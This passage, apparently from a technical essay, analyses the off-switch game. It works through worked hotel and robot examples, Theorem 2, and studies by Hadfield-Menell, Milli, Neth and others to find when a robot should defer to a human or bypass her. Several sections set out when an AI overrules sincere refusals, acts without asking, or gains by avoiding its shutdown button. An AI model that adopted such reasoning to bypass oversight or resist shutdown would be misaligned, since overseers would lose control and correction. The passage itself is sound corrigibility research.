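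p × (1 − r⁺) × e⁺ + (1 − p) × r⁻ × e⁻ > 0.

Acting is better than deferring when (1 − r⁺) × G > r⁻ × L, meaning that the human's wrong refusals block more expected gain than her right refusals avert in expected loss. Harriet's wrong refusals block 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 and her right refusals avert 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so deferring is better by 4.6, as before. A robot should also check that deferring is better than switching off, which is true if r⁺ × G > (1 − r⁻) × L. For Harriet, these are 16.2 and 1.6.

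### How general the analysis is

Four statistics are enough, although Wängberg and colleagues describe their five as both sufficient and necessary. Three of the five, p, e⁺ and e⁻, affect the result only through G and L. For example, an action that is good half the time, and worth 36 on average when it is good, has an expected gain of 18, the same as the hotel.

They also say that the analysis works for any human policy that depends on U. But the formula assumes that, among good actions, the human is no more likely to be right about the important ones than about the trivial ones, and likewise among bad actions. The owner of the papers on the desk does not fit this assumption. She approves throwing out old drafts, worth 4 to her, 90 per cent of the time, but spare copies, worth 1, only 60 per cent of the time. Using her overall approval rate for good actions, 80 per cent, the formula makes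 deferring worth 1.5. The true value is 1.65, because she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

Weighting each case by the utility at stake corrects this. The drafts contribute 2 to the expected gain of 2.25 and the spare copies contribute 0.25, so the weighted approval rate is (2 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6) / 2.25, or about 87 per cent. With this rate, the formula gives 1.65. With weighted rates for both good and bad actions, the four numbers are enough for any belief and any human policy.

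Benavoli and colleagues accept that this treatment is more rigorous as game theory but call it an "artificial setting". They find it counterintuitive to model an irrational human as minimising her own utility. They also object that this robot never learns the human's preferences, although learning from human behaviour is one of the principles behind assistance games.

Their complaint about the minimising human is about the model's realism and does not affect the robot's calculation. With only two options, a careless mistake and a deliberate choice of the worse option have the same result, so the robot needs to know only how often each wrong choice occurs. With three or more options, the results can differ. Asked to pick one of three hotels, a careless Harriet might choose the second best, while an anti-rational Harriet would always choose the worst.

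## A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school, and if something were wrong with its driving, the toddler could hardly understand the problem, let alone respond well. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it rests on the child's limited ability to reason.

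*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) contrasts a child who switches a self-driving car to manual by accident with an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow. The car should let the owner take over, but not the child. How much human error a robot should tolerate depends on how unsure it is about U and on what kinds of mistakes the human makes.

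### The same error rate for every decision

The simplest assumption is that the human's decision is wrong with probability ε, whatever the value of U. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. Acting is worth G − L and switching off is worth 0. Subtracting each of these from the value of deferring gives

- deferring minus acting = L − ε(G + L),
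- deferring minus switching off = G − ε(G + L).

The incentive to defer is the smaller of the two:

Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L).

The first term is the incentive with a rational human. The second is the expected cost of her mistakes. Blocking an action worth 10 costs her 10, and so does allowing an action worth −10, so a mistake always costs the size of U, which averages G + L. Deferring is the best move as long as

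ε < min(G, L) / (G + L).

| Robot's belief | G | L | Chance that its best guess is wrong | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 40% | 31% |
| Hotel, −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 1.2% |
| Papers on the desk | 2.25 | 1.5 | 25% | 40% |

The limit cannot exceed 50 per cent, because the smaller of G and L is at most half of their sum. It equals 50 per cent only when the robot's mean is 0, and the robot then has a reason to ask anyone who is right more than half the time.

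A robot can do better by not asking a human, even when she makes far fewer mistakes than it does. For the hotel worth between −10 and 90, Robbie's best guess is to book, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If Harriet were wrong only 2 per cent of the time, Robbie would still do better by booking without asking. Robbie's mistakes are bookings worth between −10 and 0, which lose 5 on average, while Harriet's can affect any booking, including one worth 90, and lose 41 on average. Asking her therefore avoids an average loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 from Robbie's mistakes but adds an average loss of 0.02 × 41 = 0.82 from hers.

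The papers on the desk show the opposite pattern. If the robot is wrong to throw them out, it destroys the owner's only notes and she loses 6. If it is right, she gains 3 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to ask her even if she makes mistakes more often than it does.

### A robot that may mishear

Neth finds the limit of about 1.2 per cent without assuming the human decides badly. In his version of the hotel story, Alice knows whether she wants the hotel, but Rob receives a misleading signal with some small probability ε. Rob might mishear a "yes" as a "no" over a noisy channel. Alice might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or have a strategic reason to mislead Rob. Designers may be able to fix the channel, but Neth thinks the other causes are harder to remove.

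The calculation is the same whether Alice makes the mistake or her answer is garbled on the way to Rob, because in both cases Rob misses a good booking or makes a bad one. Booking outright is worth 40. If Rob defers, a correct approval yields a booking worth 45 on average, and a mistaken approval yields one worth −5. Once the chance of a mistake, ε, exceeds about 1.2 per cent, Rob would lose more by missing good bookings than it would gain by avoiding bad ones.

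Neth also works through an error rate of 2 per cent. Deferring is then worth slightly less than 40 (39.68, by the formula above). He compares this with another option, in which Rob hears Alice's answer and then makes its own choice. Suppose Rob hears a refusal. Before asking, Rob gave a probability of 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 to a real refusal and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 to a misleading one. Rob should therefore be 84.5 per cent sure that Alice doesn't want the hotel. But booking it anyway is worth

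0.845 × (−5) + 0.155 × 45 ≈ 2.8,

so Rob books whatever it hears. Listening to her is worth 40, the same as not listening.

Consistent with Good's theorem, Rob is willing to hear the answer but prefers not to be bound by it. Neth concludes that the link between valuing information and deferring is weaker than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest. He explains Rob's behaviour partly by saying that a refusal is relatively likely to be misleading, but in his own example the chance is only about 16 per cent. Rob overrules a refusal that it thinks is probably sincere mainly because a wrongly cancelled booking would be nine times as bad for Alice as an unwanted one.

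Neth points out that the problem can arise even when people rarely give misleading answers, because one can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident. If the hotel were worth between −1 and 99, for example, Rob would stop asking once it expected more than one wrong answer in about 10,000. Neth also doubts that designers could solve the problem by building a robot that ignores the possibility of misleading signals, because an AI needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray each other.

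The human's error rate also depends on what the robot asks. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a human who wrongly tells the robot to shut off 10 per cent of the time when its plan is good. Such mistakes would reduce the robot's incentive to allow the shutdown only from 8 to 6.2 for the hotel worth between −40 and 60, but from 0.5 to −3.55 for the one worth between −10 and 90.

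The post argues that people make more mistakes judging long plans with many branches than judging single actions. Suppose Harriet has a 2 per cent chance of misunderstanding each step of a plan, and misjudges the plan if she misunderstands any step. She would then misjudge about 31.9 per cent of plans with 19 steps. If Robbie's belief about the plan's value were the same as for the original hotel, this error rate would be just high enough to make Robbie stop asking her. The post suggests having the human judge only short, simple proposals, or plans that consult her before each small step.

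### Mistakes that become rarer as more is at stake

A constant error rate implies that Harriet is as likely to approve a disastrous hotel as a slightly disappointing one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume a "noisily rational" human, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. Their equation 5 gives her policy:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The parameter β measures how unreliable she is, in the same units as U. As β approaches 0, she becomes rational, and as it grows, her decision approaches a coin toss. When U is 0, she approves half the time, whatever β is. The table shows her mistakes for β = 5.

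| Size of U | Chance of a wrong decision | Average loss from deciding this way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 27% | 1.34 |
| 10 | 12% | 1.19 |
| 25 | 0.7% | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.005% | 0.002 |

The last column is the average loss, which is the size of U times the chance of a mistake. It rises at first, then falls once the chance of a mistake shrinks faster than the size of U grows. For any β, the average loss is at most about 0.28β. With a constant error rate, the loss grows in proportion to the size of U, without limit.

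This pattern makes a large difference to a confident robot. Suppose Harriet is noisily rational with β = 5 and the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. She is wrong in 6.3 per cent of cases, about five times the limit for a constant error rate. But her mistakes lose only 0.315 on average, while asking a rational human would gain 0.5. That leaves Δ = 0.185, so Robbie should ask. To decide whether to defer, a robot needs to know which decisions the human gets wrong as well as her overall error rate.

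Benavoli and colleagues model a human who cannot tell two options apart if their utilities differ by less than a certain limit, and who never makes a mistake if they differ by more. When she can't tell them apart, she picks both, and the model applies a small penalty for her imprecision. If the robot is certain of both utilities, asking her is worse than deciding alone when the difference is within the limit. Above the limit, asking her is just as good, because she always chooses correctly.

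Real people may not follow either pattern. Someone under pressure may do worse when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that they model a very simple kind of error and that the process behind it is hard to model.

### Theorem 2

The general formula for Δ works for any belief and any policy, but it does not show directly how the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes interact. Theorem 2 separates them for a robot with a normal belief:

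Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the belief. The slope of the policy, π′(U), is how fast the chance of approval rises as U increases, and E[π′(U)] is its average over the belief. C is the event that the human "corrects" the robot, rightly or wrongly, by doing the opposite of its best guess. If μ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, so the human corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, its best guess is to switch off, so the human corrects it by approving the action.

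The proof uses an identity for normal distributions, which statisticians call Stein's lemma. For a smooth, bounded function f,

E[U f(U)] = μ E[f(U)] + σ² E[f′(U)].

The identity follows from the slope of the normal density p(u), which is −(u − μ)p(u)/σ². Rearranging, (u − μ)p(u) equals −σ² times the slope of p. Multiplying by f(u) and integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to f and removes the minus sign. This gives E[(U − μ)f(U)] = σ² E[f′(U)], and moving μ E[f(U)] to the other side gives the identity.

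Now let f be the human's policy, and write p̄ for her average probability of approving. The identity gives the value of deferring:

E[π(U)U] = μp̄ + σ² E[π′(U)].

Deferring is therefore better than switching off by μp̄ + σ² E[π′(U)], and better than acting by −μ(1 − p̄) + σ² E[π′(U)]. Since both contain the slope term,

Δ = min( −μ(1 − p̄), μp̄ ) + σ² E[π′(U)].

If μ is positive, the first quantity in the brackets is zero or negative and the second is zero or positive, so the minimum is the first. If μ is negative, the minimum is the second. In both cases the minimum equals −|μ| times the probability of a correction, which completes the proof. The paper's proof swaps these two cases, as does its equation for a robot that is certain. This time the mistake does not affect the result, because the paper defines the probability of a correction correctly.

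Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe |μ| × Pr(C) as the loss Robbie would expect if the corrections were random. The slope term is the covariance between U and the probability of approval, which equals σ² times the average slope when the belief is normally distributed. Robbie should defer if this covariance is larger than that loss.

The average slope measures how sensitive the human's decision is to U over the values the robot considers likely. Δ is negative if the average slope is negative, but even a positive slope may be too small to outweigh the other term.

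For a noisily rational human, the slope of the policy at U is π(U)(1 − π(U))/β. It is highest at U = 0, where it equals 1/(4β), and is close to 0 where she almost always approves or almost always presses the switch. For a rational human, the policy jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, and the average slope becomes the density of the robot's belief at U = 0, which is φ(μ/σ)/σ. The probability of a correction is then Φ(−|μ|/σ), and Theorem 2 reduces to the formula derived earlier.

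Wängberg and colleagues consider both the normal belief and the "soft-max" assumption (equation 5) unrealistic. The identity requires a normal belief, but Theorem 2 holds for any smooth policy, including one with quite different mistakes.

### Where the robot stops asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for a noisily rational human in three maps, for a negative, zero and positive mean. Each map has σ on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical axis, with darker colours for higher Δ. The incentive is weakest at the top left, where the robot is nearly certain and the human is very unreliable, and strongest at the bottom right, where the robot is unsure and the human rarely errs. In the maps for a negative and a positive mean, a black line marks where Δ is 0.

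The toddler's case falls in the top left corner of the map for a positive mean, where the car does best by driving on without offering the child a choice. In the same corner of the map for a negative mean, the robot switches itself off without asking. In the map for a mean of 0, deferring is best everywhere. Acting and switching off are both worth 0 on average, so the robot loses nothing when the human overrules it at random, and it gains if her decisions depend even slightly on U.

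The boundary is easier to calculate for a slightly different human. Suppose she sees U plus a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation τ (tau), and approves if the result is positive. She then approves with probability Φ(U/τ). Benavoli and colleagues use a human of this kind, who compares two options and misjudges the utility of each by an independent normal error, so τ² is twice the variance of each error. Their printed choice probability omits the factor of two, although their formula for the value of deferring includes it.

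What she sees is the sum of U and her error. From the robot's point of view, this sum is normal with mean μ and variance r² = σ² + τ². She overrules the robot's best guess when the sum has the opposite sign to μ, which has probability Φ(−|μ|/r). Her average probability of approving is Φ(μ/r). Raising μ a little raises every possible U by the same amount, so the slope of this probability with respect to μ equals the average slope of her policy, φ(μ/r)/r. Theorem 2 then gives

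Δ = (σ²/r) φ(|μ|/r) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/r).

Suppose μ and τ are both 1. If σ is also 1, Δ is −0.020, so the robot should act without asking. If σ is 2, Δ is 0.318, so it should ask. With a rational human, Δ would be 0.083 in the first case and 0.396 in the second. A human's mistakes therefore lower Δ by about 0.10 and 0.08, which makes it negative only in the first case.

### When more uncertainty weakens the incentive

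In this table, τ is still 1. The incentive rises steadily as σ grows when the mean is 1, but the result is different when the mean is 2.

| σ | Chance that she overrules the robot | Loss if she did so at random | Gain because her decision depends on U | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.046 | 0 | −0.046 |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 0.074 | 0.018 | −0.056 |
| 1.5 | 13.4% | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 18.6% | 0.371 | 0.478 | 0.107 |

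A robot with a σ of 0.5 has a stronger reason to bypass the human than a robot that is certain. At a σ of 1, Δ is −0.054, which is still lower than when the robot is certain. Δ becomes positive only when σ is close to 1.5.

This happens because the human makes more mistakes about actions that are only slightly good. If the robot is certain that U is 2, it expects her to block the action 2.3 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.046. If U is instead equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average loss rises to 0.081, because she blocks an action worth 1 about 15.9 per cent of the time and an action worth 3 about 0.13 per cent of the time. The robot is now less certain of U but still sure that the action is good, so it gains nothing from asking and loses more on average from her mistakes.

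A normal belief with a mean of 2 and a σ of 0.5 similarly gives bad actions a probability of only 0.003 per cent, so the human is almost always making a mistake when she presses the switch. A wider belief includes enough bad actions for her to do some good by stopping them.

Expanding the formula for a small σ shows when this happens. A little uncertainty weakens the incentive if |μ| is more than √2τ, or about 1.4τ, and strengthens it if |μ| is less than that. A little uncertainty also weakens the incentive with the noisily rational human of equation 5 when |μ| is more than about 2.4β. So if the human makes mistakes, the claim that a more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to defer can fail for a normal belief too.

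It does not fail with a constant error rate. G + L equals |μ| plus twice the smaller of G and L, so one can rewrite the first formula of this section as

Δ = (1 − 2ε) × min(G, L) − ε|μ|.

If the mean stays fixed and ε is below one half, adding spread to the belief never lowers Δ. Δ drops in the table because her error rate changes with U.

### Is it good for her to be overruled?

When Δ is negative, the robot acts or switches itself off without asking, so the human doesn't get to decide. If the robot's beliefs about U and about her mistakes are correct, she still gains |Δ| on average, because the robot's payoff is her utility.

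Suppose 1,000 hotels are worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, and there is a 2 per cent chance that Rob gets her answer wrong. She would like about 900 of the bookings. If Rob always asks, mistakes block 18 of these, which costs her 810. They also let through 2 of the 100 bookings she would regret, which costs another 10. If Rob never asks, all 100 bad bookings go ahead, but they cost her only 500. She is therefore better off by 320, or 0.32 per hotel, when Rob never asks, although she ends up in many more hotels that she doesn't want. This assumes that she doesn't mind Rob deciding for her. If she does, U for an unapproved booking should be lower.

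Milli and colleagues prove a more general result about robots that disobey. In each round of their model, a human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and it can obey or do something else. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it hears the human's decision before choosing whether to follow it. The robot does not know what she values but learns about it from her orders. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that chooses the action with the highest expected value, given all her orders so far. The second robot never expects to do worse, since obeying is one of its options. It always obeys if and only if she is rational.

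In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the human chose among ten actions and was noisily rational. The learning robot used a simpler estimate of her preferences but still earned more than the obedient one. As it learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. With a more erratic human, the robot eventually gained more by disobeying, but this took longer because it could learn less from her orders about what she wanted. The researchers nevertheless recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, since the robots' models of people will almost certainly be wrong.

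Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable belief about people's preferences may be right not to defer, but he objects that the off-switch game was supposed to make it unnecessary to get the details of that belief right. An uncertain robot defers to a human who never errs, whatever the exact shape of its belief. When the human sometimes errs, whether the robot defers depends on that shape, and giving it the right initial belief is presumably as hard as writing down the right reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise lists two conditions for the deference result: the robot's uncertainty must be well calibrated, and it must regard the human's interventions as sufficiently rational signals.

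Neth considers a case with higher stakes, Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Rob is quite confident that the plan is right, has some doubt that asking would reveal people's real preferences, and goes ahead. High stakes alone do not make Rob go ahead without asking. Suppose Rob gives a 99 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 1 per cent chance that it is worth −500 because people would hate the orange sky. G is then 9.9 and L is 5, so Rob asks as long as it expects fewer than about a third of answers to be wrong. But if Rob wrongly believes that people who hate the orange sky would lose only 5, L falls to 0.05, and Rob goes ahead without asking if it expects more than about one answer in 200 to be wrong.

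## A designer who makes the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants

A robot that expects the human to make mistakes may have no reason to defer to her. Greater uncertainty about what she wants usually makes the robot more willing to ask, so a designer might make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write in the preprint's introduction that complete uncertainty would give "the largest margin of safety", but that a robot with no idea what the human wants could do nothing useful for her. A later section examines intermediate levels of uncertainty.

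### The designer's problem

A designer programs a robot that will play the off-switch game with an unknown customer. The designer knows how U varies among customers, perhaps from market research, and expects the robot to get a noisy observation of this customer's U before it moves. In the paper's simulation, both U and the noise follow normal distributions.

Suppose U has mean m and variance v among customers, the noise has variance n, and the robot observes x. Bayes' rule gives the observation a weight of w = v/(v + n), and the robot's belief is then normal with

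- mean (1 − w)m + wx,
- variance wn.

A designer can make the robot less certain by programming it with too large a value of n. This widens the robot's belief, but it also lowers w, so its mean moves away from what this customer indicated and towards the average customer.

### What the simulation found

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the results in three plots, without a table of values. In the first, the game's average utility is highest when the standard deviation σ of the robot's belief equals the value that correct Bayesian updating would give. In the second, the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, keeps rising as σ grows past that value. In the third, the designer has to give up more utility to reach a given Δ when the robot has more actions to choose from.

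The peak is at the correct belief because that belief matches how often each value of U occurs among customers with the same observation, so the move that looks best to the robot is the best on average. A robot with any other belief can do no better on average. This is true for any number of actions and any kind of human.

However, utility need not fall on either side of the peak. If the robot has only one possible action, the customer is rational and asking doesn't reduce utility, deferring yields max(U, 0) whatever the robot believes. Any robot with a normally distributed belief then defers, so the first plot would be a flat line. Excess uncertainty can reduce utility only if the robot has several possible actions or the customer makes mistakes.

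Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not say whether their simulated customers make mistakes, or how many actions the robot can choose from in the first two plots. They explain that a completely uncertain robot could not pick the right action to propose, which suggests that it has several to choose from.

### Choosing between two actions

Suppose a robot can propose action A or action B to a rational customer. Across all customers, A is worth 1 on average and B is worth 0, each with a variance of 1. The robot observes each action's value to the customer with noise, which also has a variance of 1. For this customer, it observes 0 for A and 3 for B.

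A calibrated robot, which knows the true noise variance, gives each observation a weight of one half. A second robot believes the noise variance is 9 and gives each observation a weight of one tenth.

| | Calibrated robot | Robot that assumes a noise variance of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of its belief about A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mean of its belief about B | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of each belief | 0.71 | 0.95 |
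| Action it proposes | B | A |
| Its own Δ | 0.004 | 0.087 |
| True expected utility for the customer | 1.50 | 0.60 |

The second robot's incentive to defer is about twenty times as strong, but the robot is less than half as useful. It proposes A, which most customers like, although this customer has given good evidence that she would prefer B. She can stop A if it is bad for her, and there is a 24 per cent chance that she will. But she can't make the robot do B instead, so the off switch doesn't protect her from a mediocre proposal.

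These observations favour B unusually strongly. The calibrated robot proposes B when B's observation exceeds A's by more than 1, which happens for 16 per cent of customers. The second robot proposes B only when the difference exceeds 9, which happens about three times in ten million, so in practice it always proposes A. Across all customers, the calibrated robot achieves an average utility of 1.14 with an average Δ of 0.05, and the second robot achieves 1.08 with an average Δ of 0.07. The average loss in utility is therefore about 5 per cent.

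The second robot loses utility because it neglects the observations, not because its beliefs are wide. If the designer left the means at 0.5 and 1.5 but raised both standard deviations to 2, the robot would still propose B. Its Δ would rise to 0.26, but the customer would still get 1.50, because a Δ of 0.004 is already enough to make the robot ask. Raising Δ affects the robot's decision to ask only when asking has a drawback, such as the risk that the customer makes a mistake.

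### A customer who makes mistakes

Now suppose the robot has only one possible action, worth 0 to customers on average with a variance of 1. The noise variance is again 1, but the customer gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. The table shows what the robot does after two observations and the true expected utility of its choice.

| Noise variance the robot assumes | It observes 1 | It observes 3 |
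|---|---|---|
| 1/9 (overconfident) | Acts: 0.50 | Acts: 1.50 |
| 1 (correct) | Asks: 0.56 | Acts: 1.50 |
| 9 (under-confident) | Asks: 0.56 | Asks: 1.43 |

After an observation of 1, the action is bad for about 24 per cent of customers, so the robot should ask even though customers occasionally answer wrongly. The overconfident robot gives the observation too much weight and doesn't ask. After an observation of 3, the action is bad for only 1.7 per cent of customers, and a customer who is asked is more likely to block a good action by mistake than to stop a bad one. The under-confident robot asks anyway. Each of these robots loses utility in one case, while the calibrated robot chooses correctly in both. So if the customer sometimes errs, a single action is enough to produce a peak like the one in the paper.

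### Why more actions make the loss larger

To see the effect of the number of actions, suppose again that the customer is rational. Suppose also that each action's value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 among customers, and that the noise in the robot's observations has a variance of 1. We can compare the calibrated robot with one so uncertain that it ignores the observations and proposes an action at random.

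| Possible actions | Calibrated robot: utility | Calibrated robot: average Δ | Random proposals: utility | Random proposals: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With ten actions, the calibrated robot can usually find one that the customer will like a lot, and it has little doubt that this action is good, so its Δ is small. The designer can raise Δ to 0.40 by making the robot ignore what it has observed, but then the robot can no longer find the good action. With only one action, the robot doesn't have to find the best one, so the extra uncertainty does no harm.

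A milder exaggeration of the noise would not hurt here. If the robot gives every observation the same reduced weight, the action with the highest observation still has the highest mean, so the robot still proposes it. In the earlier example, the robot chose wrongly because A started with a higher mean than B. How steeply utility falls in a simulation like the paper's therefore depends on both the number of actions and how they differ before the robot observes anything.

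Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer from their third plot that giving AI systems an incentive to allow oversight will probably become harder as their decisions become more complex. The table supports this for a robot that picks the best of many options. It also shows that the calibrated robot with ten options still has a positive Δ, so a rational customer keeps control without help from the designer.

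### The lesson for designers

In Remark 2 of the IJCAI version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that designers should accurately represent the uncertainty in how the robot evaluates different actions. They add that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an under-confident one will be ineffective.

The warnings against overconfidence and under-confidence both depend on the setting. An overconfident robot with a normally distributed belief still asks a rational human, but overconfidence is a problem when the human makes mistakes or the robot has ruled out the truth altogether. If the robot has only one possible action, being under-confident serves a rational human just as well as being calibrated. Under-confidence is a problem when the robot has to choose among actions or asks someone whose answers do more harm than good.

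The preprint's introduction says that, under suitable assumptions, the robot's initial uncertainty should match the uncertainty one can reasonably have about the human. The conclusion of the published IJCAI version instead tells designers to expect a trade-off, in which giving a system a stronger reason to accept oversight lowers the value it can produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also take their results to suggest that a robot designed to accept being switched off will probably be less useful.

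The preprint's wording fits the model better, because the robot's utility and its incentive to defer conflict only when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Making an overconfident robot less confident raises both until its uncertainty matches the evidence. In the example with two actions, the robot that served the customer best also let her switch it off.

A designer who thinks the market research could be wrong should make the robot less certain than the research alone would suggest. If the noise variance could be either 1 or 9, for example, the robot should consider both values, weighted by their probabilities. This makes the robot less certain than if it assumed a variance of 1, but no less certain than the evidence warrants.

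### Two kinds of noise

In his 2021 interview on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell remembered this part of the paper differently. The host, Daniel Filan, asked why a paper meant as pure analysis discusses adjusting the robot's uncertainty by hand. Hadfield-Menell said the section was about a designer who has to guess β, the parameter for how often the human errs, and wonders whether to guess too high or too low. He was unsure which answer the paper had reached and said he would have to reread it.

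The published section is about noise in what the robot observes beforehand, not the customer's errors at the switch. Exaggerating one has the opposite effect of exaggerating the other. Suppose B is the only action, the robot has observed 3, and the customer judges U at the switch with a fresh normal error of variance 1.

| What the robot assumes | Δ |
|---|---|
| Both variances are 1 (correct) | −0.09 |
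| The observation has a noise variance of 9 | 0.13 |
| The customer's error at the switch has a variance of 9 | −0.41 |
| Both variances are 9 | −0.025 |

Doubting the observation gives the robot more reason to ask the customer, but doubting her answer gives it more reason to act without asking. If a designer tells the robot only that people are unreliable, the two effects partly cancel, and in this example the robot still acts without asking.

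Filan suggested it might be safer to assume people are more rational than they are, since the robot would then defer more. Hadfield-Menell answered that this could also cause harm, because the robot would sometimes hand control to a person who then makes a serious mistake.

In Hadfield-Menell's later work with Milli on obedience, a robot whose model left out some of the features people care about could become confidently wrong, and with enough of them missing it might disobey even the first order. Irrelevant extra features did less harm, because the robot eventually learned to ignore them. Hadfield-Menell concluded that a designer who may have missed important features should want the robot to defer for a long initial period. A robot that considers a much larger set of possible goals would defer for a long time anyway, but people would have to give it more information before it became useful.

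### Uncertainty where evidence is missing

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) retells the off-switch game but leaves out the designer's problem. He turns instead to inverse reward design, a method for working out how uncertain a robot should be about a goal that a designer has written down. The robot treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and takes into account the environment the designer wrote it for.

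In one test, the designer writes a reward function for a map with grass, dirt and a target, and the robot then has to cross a map that also contains lava. A robot that takes the reward function literally may drive through the lava, since nothing in the function penalises it. A robot that uses inverse reward design recognises that any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour on the first map, so the designer's choice of function is no evidence about how lava should be valued. It plans for the worst of the reward functions it considers plausible, so it goes around the lava.

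This robot is uncertain about lava because it has no evidence about it, but it can still use what the designer specified about grass and dirt. If the designer exaggerated the noise in everything the robot observed, the robot would become less certain about grass and dirt too. The method still needs an estimate of how well the designer writes reward functions, because this determines how closely the robot follows them. Too much uncertainty can also make this robot useless. One version of the planner compares every plan with staying at the starting point, and a robot using it tries to stay where it is when its estimates of the reward vary widely.

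## Changing the rules: costly asking, other sources of information, and robots that reason differently

In the original game, asking the human does not lower utility, there is only one decision, the human knows U, and the robot carries out her answer without reconsidering it. The proof that deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting or switching off uses each of these rules. Removing any one of them may give the robot a reason to bypass her even if she makes no mistakes.

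### A price for asking

When Robbie asks about a hotel, Harriet has to listen and think, and Robbie has to wait. Suppose this reduces their shared payoff by c, measured in the same units as U. Deferring then yields max(U, 0) − c, which is c less than acting when U is positive and c less than switching off when U is negative. Deferring is therefore no longer the best of the three moves at any single value of U.

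Deferring can still be best on average, because Robbie doesn't know which of the other two moves is right. Its advantage is now Δ − c, so Robbie prefers to ask only if c is less than Δ, and is indifferent if they are equal. Δ is 8 for the hotel worth between −40 and 60, but only 0.5 for the one worth between −10 and 90. If asking costs 1, Robbie asks about the first hotel and books the second without asking.

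A robot that is certain of U won't ask if asking reduces utility at all. Learning shrinks the incentive to ask, Δ, so even a small loss of utility from asking can eventually stop the robot from doing it. If asking reduces utility by 0.01, a robot whose mean stays at 1 still asks after three of Harriet's remarks, when Δ is 0.083, but not after fifteen, when Δ is 0.0042.

Harriet may prefer a robot that doesn't always ask before it acts. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a hypothetical robot that asks, before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion, whether it should shut off. If each question gained Harriet 0.01 in value but lost her 0.05, asking 200 times a day would leave her 8 worse off each day. According to the post, it is unclear whether a robot that skips these questions still counts as corrigible. Such a robot sometimes acts before anyone can stop it, but it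 values feedback and shuts off if told to.

Asking is also worth less when the human might not check the proposal. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch game to many rounds. In each round, an AI chooses whether to act or ask, and a human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. If the AI asks and the human trusts it, the action goes ahead unchecked. Suppose Harriet checks only half of Robbie's proposals and the rest go through. Asking is then worth ½ × 18 + ½ × 10 = 14, and the most value Robbie will give up to ask falls from 8 to 4.

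Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, if the AI gains by acting alone more often, the human does not lose. One condition is that asking is a burden. They present these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, and do not assume that the conditions hold naturally. In one simulation, an AI had to cross a grid containing lava. It learned to ask near the lava, and the simulated human learned to oversee it there, although she could only pick at random among the moves that avoided immediate danger.

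### A penalty for disabling the switch

A penalty for bypassing the human has the opposite effect. If acting without asking costs d, it is worth G − L − d, while deferring is worth G − c and switching off is still worth 0. Deferring is best as long as

c ≤ min(L + d, G).

For the hotel worth between −40 and 60, L is 8 and G is 18. A penalty of 5 raises the highest price at which Robbie will ask from 8 to 13, and a penalty of 10 raises it to 18. Larger penalties have no further effect, because at any price above 18 Robbie would rather switch itself off than ask. If the range is −60 to 40, a penalty doesn't help, because Robbie would already switch itself off if it didn't ask.

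A penalty for bypassing Alice can also make a robot defer to her when she makes mistakes. In Neth's example with a 2 per cent error rate, deferring was worth 39.68 and booking 40, so any penalty above 0.32 would make Rob ask. But if the penalty exists only in Rob's programming and bypassing Alice does her no harm, she loses 0.32 per hotel on average when Rob asks.

The penalty could also be negative. Carey points out that an AI might gain slightly by avoiding its shutdown button and using the button's physical or computing resources for something else. A gain of 1 would outweigh the 0.5 that Robbie expects from asking about the second hotel, but not the 8 from asking about the first. A robot that is certain the action is good would avoid the button for any gain at all.

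### More than one decision

Switching a robot off also prevents it from being useful later. Suppose Robbie considers three hotels, one after another. Each is worth between −40 and 60 to Harriet, and the value of one reveals nothing about the others. Harriet judges each hotel on its own and switches Robbie off whenever one is bad. Robbie then stays off, and the remaining trips go unbooked.

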